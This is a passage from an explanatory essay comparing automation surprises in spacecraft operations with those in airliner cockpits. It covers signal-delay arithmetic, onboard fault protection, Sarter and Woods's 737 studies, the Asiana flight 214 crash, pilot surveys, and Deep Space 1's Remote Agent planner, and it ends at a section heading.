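# Automation surprises discovered hours later: spacecraft operations compared with the airline cockpit

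## Automation surprise, mode awareness and the effect of signal delay

An automation surprise occurs when an automated system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. An airline pilot whose aircraft starts to climb when it should be flying level can see the change on the altimeter and disconnect the autopilot within seconds. A spacecraft operator may learn of an unexpected thruster firing from a data file that arrives hours after the firing ended.

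The term "automation surprise" comes from research on airliner cockpits, and it covers automation that fails to act as well as automation that acts unexpectedly. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, give the examples of an aircraft that flies past the point where it should have begun its descent and one that passes through its target altitude without levelling off. In their account, the problem starts earlier, when what the crew believes the automation will do differs from what its settings will make it do. Crews seldom notice this mismatch on their displays and usually discover it only when the aircraft does something odd, which may leave too little time to recover.

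Spacecraft operators can also misunderstand what their automation is doing, but unlike pilots, they are not aboard the vehicle to notice its unexpected behavior. They find out from stored records or a missing signal, after the automation's action has taken effect. "Retrospective surprise" is a convenient label for an automation surprise discovered this way, though it is not an established term in either field.

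### Modes and mental models

Many automation surprises involve modes, which are settings or states that determine how a system responds to a given input or event. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, give the example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the "VCR" button, starts a film, and then presses "mute" when the phone rings. Nothing happens, because the remote does not respond to television commands in VCR mode. The remote does not display the active mode, so the user has to remember which mode button they pressed last.

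Mode awareness is knowing which mode a system is in, what it is doing and what it will do next. Mode confusion is believing that a system is in one mode when it is in another, or misjudging what its mode will make it do. It can lead to a mode error, which *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, defines as acting in a way that would suit one configuration while the device is in another. All three depend partly on the operator's mental model, a working understanding of how the system behaves and why.

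A driving incident that Andre and Degani analyse suggests that even a good mental model would not prevent the confusion. Degani, in slow traffic on a rainy night, set his car's cruise control at 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the gas pedal and drove at 60 for about ten miles, by the end of which he had forgotten about the cruise control. On his exit ramp he lifted his foot and expected the car to keep slowing down. Just below 40 the cruise control took over again, and the car surged into an intersection, which was luckily empty.

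The cruise control had worked as designed. Pressing the pedal had overridden it without switching it off, and once the car slowed to the stored speed, the system became active again with no action from the driver. The controls look the same in that overridden state as they do when the driver has turned the system on but set no speed, so even a driver who understood the system perfectly could not tell from the controls whether the car would keep slowing or speed up. Andre and Degani conclude that to predict what a machine will do next, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, a view of the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to track its current state.

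A spacecraft team can have a good model of the spacecraft and keep a careful log of every command it has sent, but it lacks a current view of the triggering events, because these happen on board and the team hears of them late. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, point out that with simpler devices an operator had to do something before a misunderstanding about modes could matter. Newer automation can carry out long sequences of tasks alone, so a wrong setting may have no visible consequence for a long time, and operators can also err by failing to step in. They were writing about cockpits, but spacecraft ordinarily operate this way, running for extended periods on commands that the ground loaded beforehand.

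### How news of an event reaches the ground

Telemetry is the stream of measurements and event records that a spacecraft sends to Earth. The engineering part consists of thousands of measurements of switch positions, subsystem states, voltages, temperatures and pressures, according to NASA's *Chapter 11*, the onboard systems chapter of its introductory spaceflight course. The main computer gathers these readings, marks them with a count from the onboard clock, may compress them, and packs them for transmission. It then sends them immediately or stores them.

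Spacecraft need to store data because most missions are not monitored continuously. NASA's Deep Space Network has antenna sites in California, Spain and Australia, spaced so that the network can follow a distant craft as the Earth turns. But many missions share those antennas, and a spacecraft may have to point its own antenna away from Earth while it gathers data. Contact is therefore limited to scheduled periods called tracking passes. During a pass, the craft can transmit its stored data, which it later overwrites with new data.

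Operators have to distinguish two times for every event. The glossary in NASA's *Basics of Spaceflight* calls them spacecraft event time, when something happens on board, and Earth-received time, when the signal reaches the antenna. For live data, they differ by the one-way light time, which is how long a radio signal takes to travel from the spacecraft to Earth. If a record was stored for half a day before transmission, subtracting the light time from the Earth-received time gives a time that is too late, and only the record's onboard timestamp shows when the event took place.

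Long gaps between contacts are normal, and engineers design for them. Design principles that NASA makes available to its projects require a spacecraft to stay safe without help from the ground, typically for 14 days, a figure based on the interval between contacts. Under the same principles, a missed pass does not justify declaring an emergency. That seems sensible, since a ground station can fail too, and an emergency forces everyone to reschedule scarce antenna time. It also means that a silence caused by a real problem may not stand out at first.

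### Adding up the delay

People often put the difficulty of controlling distant spacecraft down to the speed of light. Light time is only one of several delays, and it helps to separate them. Suppose the clock starts when the unexpected action happens on board. The time until operators are aware of it is

A = W + L + D + R

and the earliest moment at which anything they do can take effect is

E = A + P + U + L.

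The table explains each symbol and gives its value in an invented example, in which the spacecraft is about 270 million kilometers from Earth.

| Symbol | Meaning | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| W | wait for the next contact | 5 h |
| L | one-way light time, spacecraft to Earth | 15 min |
| D | transmission of the relevant data | 20 min |
| R | recognition that the data show something unexpected | 1 h |
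| A | time to awareness | 6 h 35 min |
| P | preparing and checking a command | 4 h |
| U | wait for a chance to send it | 0 |
| L | one-way light time, Earth to spacecraft | 15 min |
| E | earliest effect of a response | 10 h 50 min |

Light time counts twice and adds up to 30 minutes, less than 5 percent of the total. If radio signals were instantaneous, the response would still take 10 hours 20 minutes. Constant tracking would reduce W to zero and shorten the response to 5 hours 50 minutes. Most of the delay in this case therefore comes from antenna schedules and the work people do on the ground, and operators of a satellite close to Earth with few contacts could discover a surprise just as late.

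Setting U to zero is also generous, because it assumes that an antenna is free to transmit as soon as the command is ready. If the first pass instead lasted four hours and the next began 24 hours after the first began, the first pass would end before the team had finished preparing the command. U would then grow to 18 hours 40 minutes and E to 29 hours 30 minutes.

Intervention can prevent a harm only if E is shorter than the time until that harm is irreversible. Suppose the unexpected thruster firing in the example has turned the solar panels away from the Sun, leaving the craft on battery power. If the battery has 12 hours of charge, the command arrives with 70 minutes of charge left. With 8 hours, the operators learn of the problem 85 minutes before the battery runs out, too late for a command to help. With 4 hours, the battery runs out an hour before the scheduled contact, and the first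 sign of trouble is that no signal comes.

These sums are rough because stages can overlap or repeat. A team may start drafting commands while data are still coming down. If the first telemetry does not explain what happened, the operators have to request more, which adds another round trip. At great enough distances, light time makes up most of the delay. Voyager 1, which NASA launched in 1977, reached a distance of one light-day in November 2026, so L alone is 24 hours. Its project manager, Suzanne Dodd, said that diagnosing anything on the craft takes two days (Foust, *Light-day journey*, 2026).

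In a cockpit W, L, D and U are close to zero, so most of the delay is the time a pilot needs to recognize the problem and choose a response. Even that can be too long. Sarter and Woods describe an airliner accident in which the crew discovered an unintended mode change only 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover with the engines at idle. E marks only the moment when a response begins to act, so the formula leaves out recovery, which may take a good while longer for an engine or for a cold spacecraft with a weak battery.

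### Responses stored on board

When E is too long, the response has to be on the spacecraft before the trouble starts. Fault protection is onboard software that detects trouble and acts without waiting for the ground. Morgan's *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* describes how engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) approach it, and gives an example from Cassini, the laboratory's Saturn orbiter. Signals from Saturn take well over an hour to reach Earth. If a valve failed to close after the craft had pressurized its fuel tanks, the pressure could reach a catastrophic level before the first warning measurement arrived. The harm would be complete before L had run out, so better schedules or staffing could not help.

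As a general rule, Morgan puts a response on board only when a response from the ground is not feasible or practical, or when action must come within a set time of the failure. Even when the software responds first, people on the ground are responsible for diagnosing the failure and returning the craft to normal operations. The software therefore needs only to keep the craft in a condition where they can still work on it.

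A fault-protection monitor compares a measurement with a threshold that engineers chose in advance. On many craft, it also counts consecutive readings past the threshold, so that a momentary blip does not trigger a response. If the condition persists, the monitor requests a stored response. Another kind of fault protection, the command-loss timer, responds to silence from Earth. It resets to a fixed value, perhaps a week, each time a command arrives. If it reaches zero, the software treats the silence as a sign that the receiving equipment has failed and may switch to backup hardware.

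The most general response is safe mode, a reduced state in which a spacecraft tries to secure power and communication and waits for instructions. The craft turns off nonessential equipment, moves to an orientation that keeps its temperature within limits, and puts its hardware in a safe condition. It sets up links to and from Earth, usually through a low-gain antenna, which carries less data than the main dish but doesn't have to be aimed precisely. It also stops the command sequence it was running. Safe mode gives operators a predictable state to work from while they look for the cause.

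Morgan explains that during a critical event, such as an encounter that the mission cannot repeat, engineers design the stored responses so that the event goes ahead, and the spacecraft's safety takes lower priority until it is over. Stored responses also have gaps. Designers assume that only one fault occurs at a time, to keep the software's behavior predictable, and they do not usually have to protect against design errors in the spacecraft or operator mistakes. Those are the sort of problems that nobody listed beforehand, so I would not expect a stored response to fit them well.

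Fault protection can itself cause a surprise that operators discover only afterwards. In October 2026 Voyager 1 was silent through two scheduled contacts, then reappeared before its team had sent any troubleshooting commands. Engineers later found that one group of thrusters had gone offline and the backups had come on, a swap the craft's software makes automatically, according to JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Conserves Power, Resolves Brief Communications Pause* (2026). The team had never seen the craft do this, and at the end of the month it was still looking for the cause of the silence.

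According to Morgan, such investigations also require telemetry with enough information for people to reconstruct the order in which the fault protection acted. A spacecraft cannot always send that information. NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026) records that on 14 November the same team learned that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data. Foust reported that the craft was still transmitting a strong carrier signal, but with no telemetry encoded in it.

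## What airline pilots know and can do when automation surprises them

Airline pilots have live instruments in front of them, so they lose time mainly in recognizing a surprise. Studies suggest that recognition can take from a fraction of a second to several minutes. It depends largely on what the pilot already believes about the system.

### Surprises on the Boeing 737-300

Much of the early evidence concerns the flight management system, a set of linked computers that can fly an airliner along a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Pilots can type a whole flight path into a keyboard unit as a series of targets, which the system then follows without further input. They can also dial a single target, such as a heading or an altitude, into a panel and press a button for the mode that will achieve it. Short labels on the main attitude display show which modes are active.

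Sarter and Woods sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots who flew the Boeing 737-300 for one airline, asking them to describe times the system had surprised them. Only 135 replied, and pilots who had been surprised may have been more likely to reply, so the survey is better evidence of what goes wrong than of how often it does. But the answers resembled those in Earl Wiener's earlier survey of Boeing 757 pilots, in which about 55 percent of pilots with more than a year on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them.

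Vertical navigation, the mode that manages programmed climbs and descents, caused the most trouble. In nine reports, the aircraft did not start descending at the programmed point. One crew had followed an instruction to level off at 29,000 feet instead of the planned 31,000, but had not changed the cruise altitude in the computer. When they reached the point of descent, the autopilot, the vertical navigation mode and the autothrottle (which moves the engines' thrust levers) were all engaged, but the aircraft stayed level. By the time the pilots had worked out why, their speed had fallen from 280 knots to 190. When they then started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path, which set off an alert at air traffic control.

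Sarter also watched ten crews learning to fly the aircraft. They picked up the standard procedures quickly, but even in the last sessions many had trouble with unusual situations. A pilot who could describe what the autothrottle does during a normal takeoff might not be able to say what that implied for an aborted one. Sarter and Woods call this inert knowledge, meaning facts that someone can recite but does not use when they matter.

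### How a mode changes without a command

Another 28 reports described mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The most common begins when a pilot selects vertical-speed mode and sets a rate of climb, which the system then holds. If the engines can't sustain that rate, the aircraft slows down. Once its speed leaves the permitted range, the system switches to level change mode, which puts a safe airspeed ahead of the chosen climb rate. The rate of climb can then change dramatically even though nobody has touched the controls. The system signals the switch to the pilot with a new label on the attitude display.

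The switch is worth keeping because it protects the aircraft from flying too slowly, but the pilot may go on reasoning from the old mode. Something similar happens when an aircraft reaches its target altitude and the system changes by itself to a mode that holds it there. A pilot who later dials in a new altitude has to engage a climb mode again, and one who forgets may wonder why the aircraft doesn't climb.

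A pilot's own input can also change the mode unexpectedly. In the 1990 Bangalore accident mentioned earlier, the pilot probably selected a lower altitude while the Airbus A320 was within 200 feet of its previous target. Because the aircraft was that close, the selection also activated a descent mode with the engines at idle. The pilot seems not to have known how close the aircraft was to the previous target, and so had no reason to expect a mode change.

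Expectation matters here because pilots check the mode labels mainly when they think a change is due. Little changes for most of a flight, so they are not looking at the labels if a change comes at another time.

Even a pilot who looks may have to piece the information together, since Sarter and Woods found that the necessary data were usually somewhere in the cockpit but spread over several displays and pages of the keyboard unit. A label names a mode, but the pilot has to remember what that mode does, which targets it is using and what would make it change again. On one airliner, pilots enter a vertical speed and a flight-path angle through the same display, where 2,500 feet per minute looks almost the same as 2.5 degrees. Designers have also reduced or removed some older cues, such as thrust levers that move with the engines' power. Weak feedback also makes learning harder, because a pilot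 who never sees that the mode has changed has no occasion to correct a wrong idea of how it works.

### What twenty pilots could predict in a simulator

Sarter and Woods tested what pilots knew by having twenty of them fly, one at a time, an hour-long trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen were experienced, averaging about 1,000 hours in computerized cockpits, and six were finishing their training on the aircraft. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller. An observer introduced failures, and the pilots answered questions during quiet stretches. The researchers built the scenario around the problems in their earlier reports.

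Few pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but most gave an incomplete answer when asked, just before departure, how to abandon the takeoff at 40 knots with the autothrottle on. Below 64 knots the autothrottle is still driving the levers toward takeoff thrust, so if a pilot pulls them back and lets go, they move forward again. Sixteen of the twenty pilots described closing the throttles, reversing the thrust and braking, but didn't mention disconnecting the autothrottle. Three of the sixteen realized the omission when the researchers asked about it directly. The other four pilots gave the right answer at once, though one did so only because he thought disconnecting the autothrottle was standard procedure.

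The pilots did little better at predicting what they would see. Five could name both important mode labels that appear during the takeoff roll, twelve could name one, and three could name neither. Crews use the go-around mode to abandon a landing and climb away, but only five pilots knew the height at which it becomes available during descent.

Later in the flight, the pilots had to say how they would get out of the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's radio beams. A crew might need to do this quickly if a controller ordered a turn to avoid another aircraft. Three pilots knew all three ways to do it, and seven knew none. Another seven gave at least one method that would have worked and at least one that wouldn't, so in a real emergency they might have lost time trying the wrong one first.

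The researchers also switched off the glideslope, the radio beam that marks the correct descent path, at about 3,000 feet. The related symbols then vanish from the attitude display, and the aircraft keeps descending at its current rate. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods did not time the delay precisely, but they concluded that a missing symbol is probably a poor way to signal a fault. About half of the pilots could not explain what losing the beam would do.

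Eleven times, pilots entered a new target but forgot to activate a mode that would act on it, and nine of these lapses were by trainees. Experience also helped with the vertical-speed mode described above. Nine of the fourteen experienced pilots could correctly say what happens if the climb rate is too high, but none of the six trainees could.

These numbers are small, and the researchers had designed the flight to find weak spots. Some of the most striking results also come from what pilots said when questioned, not from what they did. Nobody aborted a takeoff, and two pilots argued afterwards that they could have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted that a pilot who had not foreseen the problem would think to do so. Either way, sixteen out of twenty is not an estimate of how many pilots would get a real aborted takeoff wrong.

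The experiment does show that pilots with many flying hours can have gaps in their knowledge and be unaware of them. In the debriefings, one pilot commented, "I never knew that I did not know this." Sarter and Woods suggest that such gaps last because the situations that would expose them are rare and pilots can usually work around them, for example by switching to the simpler panel when the keyboard unit gets too complicated.

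### Asiana flight 214

Such a gap contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 on 6 July 2013. The Boeing 777 from Seoul was landing in San Francisco in good weather when it hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died, according to *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, a summary by the US National Transportation Safety Board.

The pilot flying was an experienced captain who was new to the 777, with about 33 hours of airline flying on it. According to *Mismanaged Descent* (Lacagnina, 2014), he had always had a glideslope to follow on those flights, but the one for this runway was out of service that day. The pilot monitoring, seated beside him, was a captain on his first flight as an instructor. A relief first officer watched from a third seat.

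Five nautical miles from the runway, the aircraft was about 400 feet above the normal descent path. The pilot had just set the selected altitude to 3,000 feet, the height to climb to if they had to abandon the landing. He then selected flight level change speed mode, apparently to descend faster. In this mode the autopilot raises or lowers the nose to hold the selected speed, and the autothrottle applies the thrust needed to reach the selected altitude. Because the aircraft was at about 1,550 feet, below the selected altitude, the thrust levers started to move forward and the nose began to rise.

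The pilot reacted to this first surprise within about three seconds. He disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. But overriding the autothrottle by hand in this mode switches it to another mode, HOLD, which cuts power to the motors that move the levers. The autothrottle was still on but no longer controlled the aircraft's speed. The label on the pilots' displays changed to HOLD, with a green box around it for ten seconds, but none of the three men noticed.

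The crew could intervene at once, but this did not protect them. The pilot's quick correction stopped the unwanted climb but also created the condition that led to the crash.

A few seconds later, they could have undone it unintentionally, but they did not. The pilot asked for his flight director, which displays steering guidance bars, to be turned off. For visual approaches, Asiana crews had an informal practice of switching both flight directors off and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. Because the autopilot was disconnected, having both off for a moment would have returned the autothrottle to its speed mode, which would have held the selected 137 knots. The NTSB's *Operational Factors*, a set of slides on the accident, records that the two switches were never off at the same time.

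The NTSB's accident report, which Albright quotes at length in a case study, gives times to a fraction of a second. The table shows them as seconds before the aircraft hit the seawall.

| Seconds left | Height (feet) | Speed (knots) | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Pilot selects flight level change speed |
| 77 | about 1,400 | about 167 | Levers reach idle; autothrottle goes to HOLD |
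| 35 | 500 | 137 | Speed reaches the target for the approach |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Speed is now below the reference landing speed of 132 |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | Instructor notices the low speed at about this point |
| 11 | 124 | 114 | Caution chime sounds |
| 7 | about 90 | 110 | Instructor calls "speed" and pushes the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | Lowest speed |
| 0 | – | 106 | Aircraft hits the seawall |

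For the first 40 seconds or so after the change to HOLD, the crew had no reason to be alarmed by the falling speed, because the aircraft had been too fast and they wanted it to slow down. At 500 feet the speed was exactly right, but the engines were turning at about 24 percent, and a steady approach would have needed about 56 percent, so the speed was bound to keep falling. The aircraft was also descending too fast. The NTSB concluded that the crew should have abandoned the landing at that point, but added that crews continue about 97 percent of unstable approaches.

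The instructor remembered seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. The aircraft was then about 18 seconds from the seawall. Tests showed that a go-around begun 11 seconds before impact would probably have avoided the crash, so the crew had about seven seconds to decide, but they did not act for about eleven. The engines responded when the instructor pushed the levers forward, and they were turning at about 92 percent when the aircraft hit.

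The pilots therefore took about a minute after the change to HOLD to recognize the problem, and a further 11 seconds to choose and make a response. The engines then needed time to build up thrust, but no time was left. Each pilot believed that it was up to the other to start a go-around, according to NTSB investigators William Bramble and Roger Cox, whose explanation appeared in AeroSafety World. That confusion may account for some of the 11 seconds.

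The chime was little help because it sounded at about the last moment when a go-around could still have worked. Its designers meant it to warn of low speed at cruising altitude, where a crew has more height in which to recover. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) suggests that an alert for the approach may need to account for height and engine response time.

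### Why three pilots missed it

Bramble and Cox's explanation starts with the crew's belief that the autothrottle was controlling the speed, which led them to give their attention to other things. When the pilot selected the new mode, he did not call it out, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. Later they had to get their landing clearance, finish a checklist and slow the descent. All of them were flying at an hour when their body clocks were set for sleep. By Bramble's account, the instructor did not notice the low speed for about 17 seconds, and the pilot flying did not notice it for at least 24.

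All three pilots told investigators that the autothrottle should have engaged by itself and held the selected speed. None could remember where the thrust levers had been in the last minutes of the approach. Both details come from *Automation exceptions and flight path management*, an article by the NTSB's operational factors investigator on the case. The investigator thinks the automation worked exactly as designed.

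The pilot flying also thought that the autothrottle would add thrust if the speed became dangerously low, as it would have on the Airbus he used to fly. The 777 has such a feature, but it does not work in HOLD.

Others at Asiana also misunderstood the system. Investigators asked several of the airline's instructors what would happen if a pilot pulled the levers back in these circumstances. Two gave the right answer, one said he did not know, and another thought the levers would advance again once the pilot released them. A simulator instructor who had been training Asiana pilots since 2006 said he had learned of the missing protection only in 2012, from an update to Boeing's manual.

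According to Cox, though, one ground instructor knew about the exception and had warned his students about it, including the pilot of flight 214. If so, the pilot had heard the crucial fact in a classroom but did not connect it with what he was doing on the approach. Sarter and Woods saw something very similar in their trainees. This suggests that a better manual might not have been enough, although the NTSB listed inadequate documentation and training among the contributing factors.

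The unintended loss of automatic speed control is only one of four parts of the NTSB's probable cause for the accident. The others are a badly managed descent, inadequate monitoring of airspeed and the late go-around. A crew that had stayed on the normal path would have had no reason to select the mode, and checking the airspeed at 300 feet would probably have saved the pilots whatever they believed about HOLD.

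### Strong and silent automation

In the Asiana case, the automation had stopped acting and the crew did not know it. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* (Dekker and Woods, 2024) describes automation that keeps acting when it shouldn't. Such automation is wrong because its model of the world does not match its actual situation, strong because it has the authority to act on that model by itself, and silent because it gives the people in charge little indication of what it is doing. Its actions would make sense if its model were correct, so there may be no component that registers a fault.

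In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, a single sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and the flight software repeatedly pushed it down. The crews could feel at once that something was wrong, but they struggled to find the cause and stop it while the software kept repeating the action. The Asiana pilots needed only to push the levers forward, but had trouble noticing that they had to. A live display and working controls may therefore help a crew notice a problem or correct it, without helping them do both.

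### How surprises usually end

Surveys of pilots give a better picture of ordinary automation surprises than fatal accidents do. De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three surprises a year. The pilots flew a median of 28 flights a month, which works out very roughly to one surprise per 110 flights. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex control modes and on duty periods of more than eight hours.

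Fewer than 10 percent of the automation surprises left the aircraft in an undesired state, and only one pilot reported damage. De Boer and Hurts estimate that a pilot has a surprise serious enough to report once every one to three years.

One pilot described programming a new approach into the flight management system while already flying the approach, which can make the aircraft turn back toward the starting point. The pilot fully understood why this happens but was still surprised for a fraction of a second.

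Even in this example, the automation acts before the pilot knows about it, so in a sense the surprise comes late. It is harmless because the aircraft is still flying safely when the pilot notices. The pilot can select another mode or take over by hand, and can see within seconds whether that has worked. The crew that missed its descent took much longer to understand what was happening, but it also had a working aircraft and enough height to resolve the problem. On flight 214, the displays and levers also worked to the end, but the aircraft ran out of height and speed.

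The survey counts only surprises that pilots noticed. If a mode changed and changed back without consequence before the pilot noticed, the pilot couldn't have reported it, so the true number of mismatches between pilots and their automation is probably higher than three a year. The unnoticed ones may also be mostly harmless, but a survey can't show that.

### Complacency or sensemaking

Researchers disagree about why pilots are slow to notice. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) compares two explanations using answers from the same survey.

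The first comes from Parasuraman and Manzey and centers on complacency. When a system works well for a long time, its operator comes to trust it too much and checks it less often. As long as nothing contradicts that trust, the habit strengthens and the operator gradually loses track of what is going on. A single failure may then greatly reduce that trust. The remedy is to make operators more resistant to complacency.

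Rankin, Woltjer and Field describe a process of sensemaking. In their model, a pilot interprets the instruments through a current understanding of the situation, or frame, and fits each new observation into it. Small discrepancies can pass unnoticed because they seem to fit the frame. When the mismatch grows too large, the frame fails, and the pilot is surprised and has to build a new one. On this view, airlines should train crews with ambiguous and conflicting information, and the system's complexity is more to blame than the pilot.

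De Boer and Dekker derived three predictions from each model. If complacency is the explanation, trust in the automation should fall after a surprise, an alarm or a colleague should often reveal the surprise, and pilots should blame too much trust or poor awareness of the situation. If sensemaking is the explanation, trust need not fall, pilots should often discover the surprise themselves, and the main cause should be a lack of knowledge about the automation.

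They judged that the answers favored sensemaking on all three counts. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent said their trust in the system had not changed, and only 9 percent reported a reduction that fell in the upper half of the scale. Of the 176 who said how they discovered the surprise, 89 percent noticed it themselves, 7 percent learned of it from an alerting system, and 5 percent learned of it from the other pilot.

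The result on trust is the most persuasive of the three, but it has limits. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, as De Boer and Dekker present it, a failure *may* reduce trust considerably, so the model allows for many failures that don't. A pilot who had pressed the wrong button would have no reason to trust the system less under either model, and 24 percent named a wrong manual input as a cause. The pilots also answered from memory, and their trust may have dropped on the day and recovered before they filled in the form.

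The 89 percent is weaker evidence than it looks, because pilots answered the survey by thinking of the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?" People who say that have usually just noticed something for themselves, so pilots would less readily recall an occasion when an alarm or a colleague had to point out the problem. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge a related problem, that pilots may prefer to remember catching the surprise themselves.

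The statistical tests do not show which model is better either. They show that the answers were not evenly spread over the available options, but neither model predicts an even spread. A real comparison would require using each model to predict in advance what share of pilots should give each answer.

### What pilots meant by "system malfunction"

Support for the third prediction, about causes, depends on how one interprets a single answer. Pilots could select several causes for their most recent surprise, and they selected "system malfunction" for 63 percent of the 180 events. Taken literally, this supports neither model, since it would mean that the equipment had broken.

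De Boer and Dekker interpret most of these answers as a lack of understanding. They distinguish a system that is broken, a system that runs correctly but not as its designer intended, and a system that does what the designer intended while the crew expects something else. They argue that the first two should be less likely than the third because aircraft certification requirements are strict.

Pilots may report a malfunction when they have misunderstood the automation. On flight 214, the instructor first thought the autothrottle was not working, when in fact it was in a mode that does not control speed. If the flight had landed safely and he had filled in the questionnaire, he might well have ticked "system malfunction". The simulator pilots who were unaware of gaps in their own knowledge might have made the same mistake.

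But the argument from reliability is weaker than it sounds. A system that rarely fails can still account for many surprises, because crews do not expect the failures. By the survey's figures, malfunctions on only about one flight in 180 would explain all the answers that mentioned them. Strict certification makes dangerous failures very rare, but it is less clear that it keeps minor glitches below that rate. The pilots could also tick a separate box for lack of knowledge about aircraft systems, and only 19 percent did.

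The percentages for trust and knowledge also seem to have different bases. De Boer and Dekker report that too much trust came up in 38 cases, or 12 percent of the 315 causes that pilots named. As a share of the 180 events, it is 21 percent. The 19 percent for lack of knowledge appears to be a share of events, and if so, pilots blamed excessive trust slightly more often than gaps in their knowledge. When the survey asked about surprises in general, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher, averaging 3.1 on a six-point scale compared with 2.9 for too much trust. Without the reinterpreted malfunctions, the answers about causes give little reason to prefer one model over the other.

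Sensemaking may still be the better account, because it more easily explains why a pilot can look straight at a changed display and not take it in, and why many pilots still trust the automation after a surprise. But Bramble and Cox needed both models to explain flight 214. The crew misunderstood the autothrottle, and they also relied on it and checked the airspeed too little while they were busy. They relied on it partly because they misunderstood it, so it is hard to see how a questionnaire could be used to assign the accident to one model or the other.

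De Boer and Dekker call for research into whether faulty mental models caused individual surprises. Flight recordings and maintenance records from the flights involved would be the obvious sources, since they could show which reported malfunctions were real.

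## Deep Space 1 in 1999: two surprises from an onboard planner

In May 1999, engineers on NASA's Deep Space 1 mission handed control of the spacecraft to Remote Agent, an experimental program that planned its own activities, and it surprised them twice within a day. Researchers can rarely tell from a questionnaire whether a surprise came from a fault or from a wrong expectation. The engineers had better evidence: a stream of event records from the program, its source code, and a copy they could run on the ground.

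Engineers on an ordinary mission write a timed list of commands and often run it through a simulator to predict how the spacecraft will respond. They then compare the telemetry with the prediction and analyze any significant difference. *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent*, by Pell, Sawyer and colleagues, describes this routine and explains how Remote Agent would change it. Operators would send goals, such as using the ion engine for up to 12 hours, and the software would work out the commands.

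Remote Agent had three main parts. A planner turned the goals into a schedule of tasks. An executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the spacecraft's ordinary flight software. A diagnosis module inferred the state of the hardware from the commands and the sensor readings. If the executive could not carry out a plan, it requested a new one from the planner.

The team still predicted what the spacecraft would do by running a copy of the software on the ground. But when the spacecraft did something else, the difference was harder to interpret than a departure from a fixed list of commands. The prediction might have been based on wrong information, the planner might have found another acceptable way to reach the goals, or something might have failed.

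### Distance and data rate

On 17 May the spacecraft was 120 million kilometers from Earth, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (1999), written by the mission's chief engineer. At the speed of light, a signal took 6 minutes 40 seconds to travel that distance, so a question and its answer took more than 13 minutes.

The link to Deep Space 1 carried about 1 kilobit per second to the spacecraft and 4 kilobits per second back, according to Nayak, Bernard and colleagues in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*. At those rates, a 100-kilobyte report would take 3 minutes 20 seconds to send to Earth, and the Remote Agent program, 4.7 megabytes when compressed, would take more than ten hours to send to the spacecraft.

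The experiment team watched the telemetry around the clock, although the spacecraft could not communicate while pointing its camera at asteroids. For most of the experiment, therefore, the team did not have to wait long for the next contact.

### A search that differed from the ground test

The team had meant to start with a 12-hour trial in which the software would only carry out a plan made on the ground. But on 6 May the spacecraft detected a problem and put itself into standby. Rayman wrote nine days later that the cause was still unknown. Recovery took about a week, and the project needed the time after 21 May to prepare for an asteroid flyby in July, so the team skipped the trial and went straight to a two-day test with planning on board.

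The packet confirming that Remote Agent was in control arrived at 11:04 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 17 May. The planner began its first plan, and the team soon saw that it was searching differently than it had in a ground test the day before.

The planner builds a plan one choice at a time. When a choice leads to a conflict, the planner backtracks, going back to try something else. One of the team's displays plotted the depth of the search against the number of steps taken. A search that never backtracks produces a straight diagonal line. Bernard, Dorais and colleagues report in *Remote Agent Experiment* (2000) that the line from the spacecraft strayed from the diagonal because the planner was backtracking significantly more than it had on the ground.

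Backtracking is normal, but the planner had a time limit, and a search that backtracks repeatedly may run out of time. In early 1999 the team found 22 new problems with the planner, and in most of them the planner worked correctly but could not finish in time. The engineers designed the two-day test to avoid the worst cases, but their last round of tests still suggested that the planner would fail at about 0.5 percent of possible start times.

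This time the planner finished and the plan was correct, but the result differed from what the team had predicted from the ground test. The team traced the difference to a file listing the asteroids that the spacecraft could photograph to work out its position. The file on board did not match the one on the ground computer, so the planner, though working properly, was solving a slightly different problem from the one in the test.

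Bernard et al. and Rayman both present this episode as a demonstration of the planner's robustness. It is fair evidence that the planner could handle unrehearsed goals. But the team had not intended to change the goals, and a correct plan does not show that the file was correct. If the file had listed unsuitable asteroids, the planner might still have produced a good schedule for photographing them.

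The mismatch made the developers uneasy, and Bernard and colleagues admit that this reaction resembled the objections of people who distrusted autonomous spacecraft. They answer that they had tested how the planner handled each kind of picture request, though not this combination, and they think confidence in the parts can build confidence in the whole.

Their own testing gives some reason to doubt this. One planner problem arose only for certain combinations of three quantities: the engine's start-up time, the time until the next session of asteroid pictures, and the length of a turn. The test cases covered pairs of values, so they could not reliably find the problem. The report also says the models were hard to validate because different parts could interact unexpectedly. Testing the parts separately would not have exposed those interactions.

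### An engine that stayed on

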